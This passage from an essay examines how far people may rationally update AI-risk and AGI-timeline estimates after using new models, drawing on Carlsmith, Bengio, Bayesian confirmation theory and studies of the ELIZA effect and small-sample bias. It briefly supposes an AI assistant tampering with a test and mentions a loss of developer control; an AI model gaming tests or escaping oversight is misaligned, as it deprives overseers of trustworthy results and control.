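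Axios reports that Hinton, whose own recent figure was 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Applying the limits can't make a guess accurate, but it can show that two guesses are inconsistent.

They also assume that a person trusts her future judgment. A man who knows that he will feel sure of his driving after four drinks shouldn't feel surer of it now. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes the required trust as complete deference to an advisor's way of responding to evidence. If you defer in this way, you should believe what you expect the advisor would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Your future self can be such an advisor, with an adjustment for anything you will have forgotten. Someone who expects a new model to frighten her beyond reason can therefore predict a large rise in her credence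 without raising it today, but she should then discount the fear when it comes.

### A "scary smart" GPT-6

When Carlsmith wrote his essay in May 2023, GPT-6 was only a name for some future model. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. From a distance, she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is then

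0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

GPT-6 comes out and is scary smart. After seeing it up close, she puts the risk at 50%. By the first limit, this is consistent only if she had given such a model a probability of at most 18/50, or 36%, but she had given it 80%. Even 36% assumes no risk at all if GPT-6 had been a disappointment. If she keeps her 10% for that case, the figure falls to 20%, since 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, her original estimate.

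If she had known how she would react, and trusted the reaction, her estimate beforehand should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Her actual estimate was less than half that. Carlsmith's explanation is that she relied on her feelings while the model was still far away and she felt nothing about it.

A bookmaker who could predict her reaction could take money from her. Before the release, he offers to buy a ticket from her for $30 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She puts the risk at 20% in that case, so she values the ticket at $20 and agrees. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she has to sell the ticket for $30, though she now values it at $50.

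Carlsmith stops there, but the bookmaker can make her loss certain. He offers to sell the ticket back to her for $45, which looks like a bargain at her new estimate. She buys it and ends up $15 poorer. If GPT-6 disappoints, she doesn't buy the ticket back and loses nothing, so before the release he also offers her a side bet. She wins $3 if GPT-6 is scary smart and loses $12 if it isn't, which is fair given her view that there is an 80% chance that it will be. With the side bet, she loses $12 whatever happens, although every deal looked fair or better to her when she made it.

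Carlsmith sets aside the problem that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The bet only makes the conflict between the bettor's earlier and later estimates easy to see. She could suffer a similar loss without betting, for instance if she turned down a job in alignment research when her estimate was 18% and regretted it when her estimate reached 50%.

### Carlsmith's own 5%

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. The 5% estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, implied a conditional risk of about 8%. He was in effect predicting that if he one day saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about this, he realised he expected to be much more frightened. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%.

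Changing his timeline alone could not have raised his estimate above 8%, so he must have raised the conditional risk. If he kept his 65% probability that such AI would arrive, the conditional risk had to rise to at least 15%.

The second limit implies that in 2021 Carlsmith should have given his estimate at most a 50% chance of ever doubling. It doubled within about a year. He asks whether he received enough worrying evidence in that time and answers "Maybe", but he also says the 5% may just have been wrong. The doubling by itself proves little, because events with a nearly 50% chance happen often.

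The date of the revision matters more, because he made it six months before ChatGPT came out. He says he did so largely by asking himself how he would feel when faced with a much more capable machine. Someone who trusts her future reactions should use them this way, by predicting them and adjusting her estimate before the machine arrives.

### Bengio's shift with assumed starting points

Bengio's 2023 timeline put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 90% or more. His earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" did not include a probability, so any calculation of his update has to assume one.

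If he had given 10% to human-level AI arriving within 20 years, he moved from odds of 1:9 to odds of 9:1, which takes a Bayes factor of 81. By the first limit, he can have given at most a 10/90 chance, or about 11%, to seeing the evidence that moved him. The table repeats the calculation for less sceptical starting points. Its last column gives the highest probability the evidence could have had if human-level AI is more than 20 years away, assuming the evidence was certain to appear if human-level AI is closer.

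| Assumed earlier credence | Bayes factor needed to reach 90% | Highest probability with which he can have expected the evidence | Highest chance of the evidence if human-level AI is further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 36 | 22% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 33% | 4.8% |

Even the 10% may be too high. If Bengio meant the old range in his FAQ, 20 to 100 years, as a 95% interval, with the remaining 5% split equally between earlier and later dates, then he had given arrival within 20 years a probability of only 2.5%. Moving from 2.5% to 90% takes a Bayes factor of 351.

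However, the 90% may overstate his final estimate. In testimony to the US Senate that July, Bengio (2023) said only that he and other leading scientists believed human-level AI "could be developed" within two decades, and possibly within a few years. If his estimate was about 60%, then reaching it from 10% requires multiplying the odds by 13.5, which is much easier to defend.

The chatbots alone don't justify an update by a factor of 81. That would mean that models as good as GPT-4 had at most about a one-in-80 chance of existing by 2023 if human-level AI was more than 20 years away. LeCun described roughly such a world, where machines handle language well but still lack essential ideas, and it seems much more plausible than that.

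Bengio also had evidence from his own research on deliberate reasoning. When two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their Bayes factors multiply, so two pieces with a factor of 9 each would be enough. The chatbots would take him from 10% to 50%, and the research from 50% to 90%. But he had been doing this research for more than two years, so his earlier estimate should already have reflected at least some of it.

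Perhaps the research had little effect on his estimate until the chatbots appeared. Suppose he had thought that human-level AI within 20 years required machines to master language very soon. If he had given that an 11% chance, and had been 90% sure that the reasoning would follow within the 20 years if they did, his earlier credence would have been 0.11 × 90%, or about 10%. Seeing machines master language would have been enough to raise it to 90%.

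This is the most extreme case the first limit permits, and it is a little too extreme, because machines might have mastered language in 2028 instead and learned to reason soon afterwards. If he had given human-level AI within 20 years a 5% chance even without an early breakthrough in language, he would have had to give the breakthrough itself only about a 6% chance.

### The same reaction in two people

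Bengio's own descriptions of his surprise fit such low figures. He called the models' mastery of language "completely unexpected" for himself and many others. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled realising with ChatGPT that things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He said both things after changing his mind, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast from 2021 would be, but nothing in his account suggests that he had expected the models.

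Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast and had no particular theory on which the trend would stop. He gives no figure, but if he had put 80% on models about as good as GPT-4 arriving by the spring of 2023, their arrival could have multiplied any of his credences by at most 1.25. Suppose he and Bengio had both gone from 10% to 90% on human-level AI within 20 years after using GPT-4. Bengio's change could have been consistent if he had thought such models unlikely enough beforehand, but Carlsmith's could not, because the evidence justified a credence of at most 12.5%, however strong it felt to him.

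By 2023, the evidence could justify a larger update for people who had foreseen less of the progress. Those who had followed the trend and expected it to continue should have shortened their timelines when they first understood it, so they would have had less reason to shorten them further.

Carlsmith could still have had good reason for a large update if GPT-4 had done something he didn't expect. He gives the example of someone whose risk estimate, given a scary smart GPT-6, averages 10%. She might see a 5% chance that meeting such a model will raise her estimate to 99%, a 5% chance that it will lower it to almost nothing, and various chances of ending up in between. Her numbers are consistent as long as these possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average 10%. It would be consistent for her to be horrified by something particular about the model that she had thought unlikely, but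 not merely by its being as good as she predicted.

### How far worry may predictably rise

Some people should expect to grow more worried, even if they think things will probably go well. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. The passenger is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and she knows that if there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. She thinks that a waterfall, if there is one, has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%.

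If she passes the one-mile point without seeing a sign, her probability rises to 10%. She could have predicted this rise with 80% confidence, even though it moves her towards something she thinks probably won't happen. The rule still holds, because an 80% chance of going up by two percentage points balances a 20% chance of going down by eight.

Grace's other example is more familiar. You plan to leave on a long drive at three o'clock, but the trip may be cancelled. Your chance of having an accident today should rise slowly as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then fall gradually during the drive as less road remains.

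Someone who thinks that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, and will probably be safe, is in much the same position as the passenger. Each year in which progress doesn't stall makes arrival more likely, so her worry should rise. But if she learns only about whether AI will arrive, her worry should stop rising once she is certain that it will. For the passenger, the equivalent rise is from 8% to 10%.

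A passenger who sees no sign and decides that she has a 50% chance of dying has updated much too far. Going from 10% to 50% takes a further Bayes factor of 9, and from the missing sign she can learn only that there is a waterfall, not how big it is. She would also have to hear something like a roar that big waterfalls make nine times as often as small ones. A more capable model is mostly like the missing sign, while evidence that developers can't control their systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, is more like the roar.

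The example also assumes she can't hear the waterfall from a distance. Carlsmith thinks clues about AI will often arrive early, but regards their timing as an open question. If no clue can reach the passenger in time, she should stay at 10% until she goes over the edge. If the sound is certain to reveal the waterfall's size before she reaches the edge, then at the one-mile point she should be 90% confident that her fear is about to disappear.

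## When a felt reaction carries information

The rules about expected evidence limit how far a person may change her mind, but they don't settle whether a feeling can be a good reason to change it. There are at least four arguments that it can. One mostly supports a change in behaviour, while the others could justify a new probability.

### When the gut catches up with the head

Carlsmith expected language models to improve fast. When he first used one of the new models of early 2023, none of his explicit beliefs turned out to be wrong, yet his gut reaction was "real deal" and "fire alarm". Trevor Levin suggested he call this "noticing your non-confusion". The name reverses the common advice to notice your confusion, since being confused means one of your beliefs is probably wrong.

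Carlsmith attributes his update to a failure of imagination. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but it had not occurred to him that people might one day talk to a much smarter machine. He thinks that when he tried to picture human-level AI, he pictured almost nothing. Some part of him then updated when a somewhat smarter AI answered him in a human-sounding voice.

Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) discusses the Skywalk, a glass-floored platform over the Grand Canyon. A visitor can believe that the glass will hold her and still tremble when she steps onto it. Gendler attributes the trembling to an alief, a state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and that something in the surroundings can trigger without conscious thought. The visitor feels more alarm than her beliefs warrant. Carlsmith felt less, since he believed the arguments about AI but still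 expected, at a gut level, that life would go on as normal.

This suggests a modest defence of the felt update. Suppose a person's explicit estimate already rests on good reasons, and her automatic responses lag behind only because the subject is hard to picture. Using a new model makes it easy to picture, and her responses then match her estimate. She is better off, although she has learned nothing about AI.

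If that is what happened, her stated probability should stay the same, but her behaviour should change. Someone who has said "10%" for years without considering whether to act on it might now change jobs. Bengio's delayed emotional grasp of Russell's argument was partly a change of this kind.

Carlsmith gives an example of a gut reaction that should not have changed his probability of living in a simulation. In April 2023, he opened a paper about 25 artificial agents that lived in a world like the computer game The Sims and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt his gut move towards the view that he was living in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing such agents someday, and a friend had recently told him to expect them. He concluded that his gut had "lost points".

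A stated probability should change if gut-level doubts had been holding it down. Suppose someone thinks the arguments support a 20% risk but says 10% because the danger doesn't feel real. Carlsmith used to treat such doubts as an important signal, and he still thinks they can be. He now gives them less weight on AI, partly because people are so bad at believing, at a gut level, in other things that haven't happened yet. Most people don't expect at a gut level to die, for example, and this is hardly evidence that they won't. If she decides that her doubts came only from a lack of imagination, she should drop the discount and say 20%. This reasoning doesn't justify going to 50%, however frightened she feels.

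All of this assumes that she knows what she believed beforehand. If someone claims to have expected GPT-4 but lived as though nothing like it was coming, perhaps she never expected it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that someone who sincerely says the races are intellectually equal, but often reacts as if they were not, is in an in-between state of belief. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. If either is right about Carlsmith, the encounter may have changed what he believed about AI, not just his mood.

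*Alief or belief?* (2014) discusses whether we should identify a person's beliefs by what she sincerely endorses or by what she does and feels. For credences, what she did before the release is probably the better guide, because a credence should show in what she would bet. If she had planned her career around the trend or written down a forecast, she really did expect it. If she had done nothing like that, her gut feeling may have been her real estimate, which would make her reaction a genuine update with the usual limits on its size. Carlsmith recalls that some people he knew "really bet" on the scaling trend, but he mentions no bets of his own. He thinks his growing worry that spring might have been consistent with Bayes' rule, but he suspects he had "just been messing up".

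### Working out what known facts imply

Someone who has known about the scaling laws since 2020 apparently can't count them as new evidence in 2023. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, showed that this harmless-looking principle has strange consequences. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity, general relativity, on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, but other physicists still found the argument extremely powerful. According to Bayes' theorem, for a theory T and evidence e,

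P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

If everyone is already certain of e, both P(e) and P(e given T) are 1, and the formula leaves P(T) unchanged. That would mean Mercury's orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory, which is absurd.

One could try using the credence physicists had in the anomaly before they discovered it. Glymour doubts that such a number exists. Le Verrier computed the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by a different method in 1912. Confidence in the anomaly grew over decades, so there is no obvious moment of discovery.

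In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber traces the problem to the standard theory's unrealistic assumption that people are logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Einstein, for example, already knew about Mercury, but he had to discover that his equations accounted for it, and this discovery raised his confidence. Garber thinks not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

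He therefore treats "h implies e" as a statement that a person can be unsure of and can learn like any other fact. In his numerical example, someone is certain of e, gives 40% to a hypothesis h and 40% to the statement that h implies e, and gives 30% to both being true. When she works out that h does imply e, her credence in h becomes

30% / 40% = 75%

If she had found that h doesn't imply e, her probability would have dropped to 10% / 60%, or about 17%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible results average to her original 40%. Conservation of expected evidence therefore also applies to discoveries made by reasoning alone.

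A person who tried GPT-4 could use the same defence. She may have known since 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models grow, that test scores tend to improve as loss falls, and that companies could afford much larger models, but never put these facts together. Trying GPT-4 leads her to do so, and she realises that they made a model like this likely and make better ones likely too. She has learned a connection between things she already knew, which is a legitimate reason to change her credence, even though she could have worked it out by reasoning alone in 2020.

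Not everyone who knew the scaling laws can use this defence. Garber points out that a hypothesis built specifically to account for some evidence gains no support when it turns out to do so. Similarly, a researcher who expected rapid progress because of the scaling curves has already counted them and can't count them again when using GPT-4 reminds her of them. Garber also says that applying his account to a historical case requires checking that the scientist was really unsure of the connection and that discovering it changed his mind. A person could have asked herself the same two questions in 2023.

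The comparison with Einstein is imperfect, because his equations yield a definite figure for Mercury's orbit, while the scaling laws forecast only loss and imply nothing definite about human-level AI. Later philosophers have extended Garber's idea to hypotheses that explain the evidence without implying it. These extensions would suit AI better, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that they are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of Garber's type can work, and that ordinary Bayesian methods already solve the problem of old evidence straightforwardly.

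Glymour agreed with Garber that the discovery of a connection is what matters, but he denied that the connection is simply logical implication. He thought philosophers should study what it consists of rather than how much it raises anyone's credence. His complaint applies here because a person can feel "now I see where this is going" without having found a sound connection. If she has found one, she should be able to write it down so that other people can check it. Before GPT-4, there was some evidence that lower loss would lead to better test scores, as Lanrian's extrapolation showed, but much less that better test scores would lead to machines that can do everything people do. So this defence can support a large update about the next model but only a smaller one about human-level AI.

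An expert could know all the premises for years without drawing the conclusion. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, explains how this happens with a quiz question. You may be unable to name a country with three u's in its name, yet agree immediately if someone asks whether "Uruguay" has three. Fleisher treats the mind as a set of fragments that operate during different tasks, each with its own probabilities and available information. A researcher might have the scaling laws available while she reviews a paper but not while she thinks about her children's future. If so, what Carlsmith calls the head and the gut may partly be two fragments with access to different facts.

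Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that his worry may vary so much from day to day because people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind at different times. A session with an impressive model may then bring neglected facts to mind and push others out. Fleisher warns that without constraints on these fragments, a theorist could justify any conclusion by picking a convenient one. Similarly, someone who has just remembered reasons for alarm should also recall her reasons for doubt before she settles on an estimate.

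### Evidence that nobody can put into words

People sometimes learn something from using a model but can't say what. Bayes' theorem, as usually applied, needs a statement to update on, such as "the model passed the bar exam". Richard Jeffrey objects in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that "the senses are not telegraph lines" and don't deliver such statements ready-made.

Jeffrey borrows an example about a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know that the reader is one of two actors, Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and give each about 50%. As soon as you hear the voice, you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound rightly convinced you, but you couldn't describe them or recognise a correct description of them. Jeffrey doesn't think this makes you irrational. People recognise their friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

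His rule tells you how to adjust your other beliefs after such an experience. Divide the possibilities into cases E_1, E_2 and so on, exactly one of which is true. Let p be your credences before the experience and q your credences after it. Then for any hypothesis H,

q(H) = q(E_1) × p(H given E_1) + q(E_2) × p(H given E_2) + …

The rule requires that the experience change how likely you think each case is, but not how likely you think H would be in each case. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. For example, hearing the voice doesn't alter your views about whether Olivier loved the actress Vivien Leigh or whether Gielgud did. It changes your credence that the reader loved her only by changing your credence about who is reading.

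The rule also applies to an hour with a new AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is unsure whether the model can follow arguments unlike any it met in training. She gives this 30% before she tries it. She also gives a 50% chance to human-level AI within twenty years if the model can do this, and 10% if it can't. Her credence in human-level AI within twenty years is then

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

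She talks to the model for an hour. She can't list what impressed her, but something in the way it handles her objections leaves her 80% sure that it can follow new arguments. Her credence in human-level AI within twenty years becomes

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The rule would also cap her at 50% even if she came away certain that the model can follow new arguments.

The defence is that people can respond correctly to features they can't describe, and that an hour of conversation contains many such features. So the woman can update on her reaction without first justifying it in words, and she can use Jeffrey's rule to revise her other beliefs accordingly.

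But the 80% is an input to the rule, and the arithmetic would be the same if she had reached it because the model flattered her. Jeffrey claims only that, when rigidity holds, his formula is the one that makes her new credences fit together. It doesn't settle whether her hour with the model justified a move from 30% to 80%, which is the question that matters most for judging a felt update.

Rigidity can also fail. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov changed what Hofstadter thought a machine's victory at chess would mean, so he couldn't have used his old conditional credences to update. An hour with GPT-4 might similarly convince someone that a machine can argue well without being close to human-level AI, and her 50% would then be out of date. Jeffrey says that his rule is not always right. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that the rule isn't always safe even when rigidity holds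 and the observations aren't misleading.

Someone who recognises Gielgud's voice has heard many voices and found out whose they were. Nobody has had the same chance to learn what a chatbot feels like when human-level AI is near, because nobody has used many chatbots and then found out which of them came shortly before it. This is a strong reason to distrust an inarticulate conviction that AGI is near.

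The woman in the example can partly avoid this problem, because her reaction is about the model in front of her. She can check it by predicting which new problems the model will solve and counting how often she is right. If she does no better than chance, she should go back to 30%. If she does well, her impression deserves some trust even though she can't explain it. She still needs ordinary arguments for the 50% and the 10%, which her experience with the model can't supply. That experience helps even less with whether developers could control a human-level AI.

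### Trusting a later self

Another defence appeals to the advantages of hindsight. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the reflection principle in a paper called "Belief and the Will", which Eagle reprints in *Philosophy of Probability*. According to this principle, a rational person's credences should satisfy

P_now(H, given that her later credence in H will be x) = x

If she were sure she would be 70% confident in H next year, she should be 70% confident in it today. The usual justification is that her later self will know everything she knows now and more, and will reason just as well. If so, she should presume that her reaction to a future model will be sound.

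Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying. She knows that once she is on the plane, her gut estimate of the chance of a crash will rise to, say, one in ten. The reflection principle implies that she should already accept that estimate before she boards, which is clearly wrong because her fear is not evidence about the plane.

As with the driver who has had four drinks, the principle holds only if the later self will reason well. A person has to judge whether her felt reaction is sound before she applies the principle, so the principle can't show that it is. Carlsmith accepts that this is "a judgment call". He tends to trust his future self about AI, mainly because that self will have much more data. This is a good reason to trust the Carlsmith of 2030 over the Carlsmith of 2023, but a much weaker reason to trust a person's view an hour after a release over her view the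 day before, if the model is about as good as she predicted.

He also thinks that being close to something helps with what he calls realization, as opposed to belief. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, he writes, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. The comparison may support a different conclusion from his, because a probability of catastrophe is more like the count, and a soldier who has just watched a friend die is not the best person to estimate the army's total losses. The soldier's knowledge mainly concerns how much each death matters, and therefore how hard people should try to prevent deaths.

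Carlsmith could reply that the soldier's kind of knowledge sometimes changes a probability estimate too. If the word "superintelligence" makes someone think of a slightly better laptop, her 5% is an estimate of the danger from slightly better laptops. Once she understands the word, she may need a different number. That is plausible for people who had never thought carefully about what the word implies, but less so for those who had studied the arguments for years.

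A person can judge whether her fear is more like the phobia or more like a discovery by checking how well it has tracked danger in the past. The fearful flyer is terrified on safe and unsafe planes alike, so her terror has a Bayes factor of about 1. If someone has been equally alarmed by every major release, including the disappointing ones, her alarm at the next one carries little information. It carries more if she stayed calm through several releases before one model alarmed her. Even so, she has probably lived through only a handful of releases, and she can't yet check which of them were steps towards disaster.

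The reflection principle also requires deferring to a later self who turns out to be less frightened. Carlsmith says that if he one day looks at a human-level AI and finds that it isn't so scary after all, he should take this as evidence that his present self is missing something.

### Saying "oops"

Suppose none of these defences succeeds. A person has gone from 0.1% to 10% in a year, the new models were about as good as she expected, and she can't point to any evidence or reasoning that justifies the jump. Her 10% could still be right, because the mistake may be in the earlier estimate.

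Carlsmith imagines someone who had used Thorstad's old figure of 0.00002%. She sees worrying demonstrations and is tempted to say 20%. Then she remembers the limits on updating and calculates that she should have given herself at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%, so she lowers her new estimate to fit the old one. Carlsmith thinks this would be a mistake, because her old figure may have been "way too low". She also probably had only that number, without a full set of expectations about what she would come to believe.

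In his example, someone asks you for the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. The questioner objects that your estimate has risen ten-billion-fold without any new evidence. But you never had a precise credence about potatoes and were just guessing how many zeros to use. Estimates of AI risk are more considered than that, but people who gave very low ones in 2022 may not have chosen the exact number much more carefully.

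Jeffrey's general view of learning allows such repairs. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes this view as denying that there is any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. If a person's first estimate has no special authority, its conflict with a new estimate is only a weak reason to reject the new one.

Carlsmith advises such a person to "just say 'oops'" and try to get the right answer now. He applies this advice to his own 5%, and he thinks people who are nearly certain of doom should be just as ready to follow it when they see signs of hope. He suspects they usually hesitate out of embarrassment or group loyalty rather than respect for probability theory, and he asks others not to mock them for changing their minds.

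People can use "oops" to excuse any jump in their estimates. The person with the flying phobia could say it too, during takeoff. Carlsmith allows that an earlier self may have been tracking evidence that the later self has lost sight of, and that gut reactions can be skittish. A sensible precaution is to look for the mistake in the old estimate without relying on the new feeling. Carlsmith did this with his 5% when he worked out, before ChatGPT existed, how much confidence in safety it implied. Someone who finds such a mistake has a good reason to abandon her old number, though she still needs arguments for the new one. If her only objection is that the old number no longer feels right, she should still give that number some weight until she can explain what was wrong with it.

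## When a felt reaction misleads

Using an AI system can move people's convictions further than the evidence justifies, or in the wrong direction. One reason, which long predates ChatGPT, is that people tend to assume that anything that answers them in good sentences has understood what they said.

### Fluent language read as a mind

In the mid-1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It matched simple patterns in what a user typed and turned the user's words into questions. When one user wrote that she was unhappy, ELIZA returned a question about whether coming there would help her not to be unhappy. Nothing in the program represented what unhappiness is, but many users began to credit it with understanding and motives. Weizenbaum later wrote that he had not realised how quickly such a simple program could cause "powerful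 delusional thinking" in normal people.

This tendency became known as the ELIZA effect, and it can persist in people who know how the program works. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense. Because they avoided its failures, they could talk to it for an hour and learn almost nothing about what it understood. Perhaps fewer of them were deluded than Weizenbaum thought, though. Someone who badly needs to talk may confide in a program much as she would in a diary, without believing that it cares.

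Hofstadter wrote about the ELIZA effect in the 1990s, long before ChatGPT alarmed him. His example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. He may not have fallen for the effect in 2023, since the new models could do far more than rephrase a sentence, but his fear rested partly on the coherence of what they wrote.

The best-known recent case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known exactly what it was, he would have thought it was a "7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Language Log's *Sentient AI* (2022) quotes the interview and Google's reply that there was no evidence for his claim and lots against it. Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*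 (2022) reports that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google had fired him by the end of July, according to Prater's *Google's AI chatbot* (2022).

Lemoine offered his conversations with LaMDA as evidence of sentience. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a colleague joined several chat sessions into one interview and edited some of their own prompts, though never LaMDA's answers. Readers therefore saw a conversation that had not taken place in that form. But even a complete record would have been weak evidence. A language model is likely to produce moving remarks about an inner life, such as Bing's talk of wanting to be free, whether or not it has one, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

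The transcripts were much better evidence of how well a machine could hold a conversation than of whether it was sentient. Anyone who dismissed them completely because the claim about sentience was wrong would have been less prepared for ChatGPT, which came out five months later.

What people have heard about a chatbot also affects what they feel when they use it. In an experiment that MIT News described in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 310 people to be told that an AI had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group then talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA. Those told it cared found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Someone who tries a new model after reading that it gives discerning people a "feel the AGI"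 moment has been primed in a similar way. If she then feels it, part of her reaction comes from what she read, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What is hard for people

A person who can solve difficult equations can nearly always add two numbers, and people seem to expect the same of machines. In the experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's performance on maths problems was unrelated to how hard people found them, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it. One of the researchers explained on the podcast Colloquy that this makes people overestimate AI on problems they find easy and underestimate it on hard ones. The error persisted after participants had seen many of ChatGPT's answers.

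*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related mistake, in which participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they had observed otherwise. Someone who expects this will think better of everything the model does after one brilliant answer, and worse of it all after one silly answer. Such judgments can be badly wrong. GPT-4, for example, did well on the bar exam but very poorly in competitive programming.

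People also expect AI to make the choices they would make themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but predicted other people's choices considerably better. This error could make someone too relaxed about AI. A user who would never tamper with a test may find it hard to imagine that the polite assistant she talks to every day would.

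### Conclusions from a handful of trials

Anyone who tries a new model sees a small sample of what it does. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people choose from a small sample. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that gamble, and students could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

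| Choice | Took the first option after reading the odds | Took the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points, or 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points, or 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |

The students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if rare events were less likely. In the first row, the rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing, and the samplers mostly ignored it.

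The main reason is that they stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. If an event has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

If an event has a 2.5% chance of occurring on each press, someone who presses eight times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Across the six problems in the experiment, 78% of the samplers saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability.

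Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error explains almost all of the effect. They reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose probability estimates closely matched what they had seen (the median correlation was 0.97). The students judged their samples well, but the samples were unrepresentative. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error is only part of the explanation. Either way, a chatbot user has the same problem, because she too has seen only a few trials.

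Suppose a chatbot does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 500. Someone who has had 100 conversations with it has an 82% chance of never having seen this, and may find the warnings exaggerated. But among millions of users, it would happen thousands of times a day. Hands-on experience can therefore make people too calm as well as too frightened. Someone who has only read Roose's exchange with Bing has the opposite problem, because they know one bizarre conversation in detail but don't know how many ordinary ones there were.

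Small samples also distort public reports of what models can do. If 1,000 people each give a new model 20 hard tasks and it succeeds at 10% of them overall, the average tester sees two successes, but about 43 testers see five or more. If those 43 are the most likely to write about it, the public will hear mostly from people who saw the model do more than twice as well as usual, even if no one exaggerates.

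### Weak evidence overread, strong evidence underread

People also misjudge how strong a single piece of evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told participants that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. For example, if 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck were diamonds, drawing a diamond should make someone 60% sure that the deck is green. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, from nearly worthless to very strong, and analysed the answers of 500 people.

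When the right answer was below 60%, people gave answers that were too high. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. When the right answer was above two thirds, their answers were too low. If we measure strength by the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, the curve that best fits the results is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

On this curve, someone who starts at 50% moves to about 54% after seeing a card that should move her to 52.5%, but only to 83% after seeing one that should move her to 90%. People overreact to cards with a Bayes factor below about 1.8, which should move them from 50% to 64%, and underreact to stronger ones.

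For someone who expected it, seeing a single impressive chatbot is probably weak evidence by that standard. But the distortion is small. If the same curve applied to her, evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.2 would move her from 20% to 24% instead of 23%. A distortion this small can't explain a move from 2% to 30% in a month.

But small errors can add up for someone who sees a new demonstration every few days. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 1.1, should together multiply her odds by about 7. If she overreads each of them as the curve predicts, she multiplies her odds by about 19, and her probability rises from 20% to 83% instead of 63%. This may overstate the danger, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards. Demonstrations of AI are rarely independent, however, and ten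 videos of the same model doing similar things provide much less evidence than ten independent demonstrations would.

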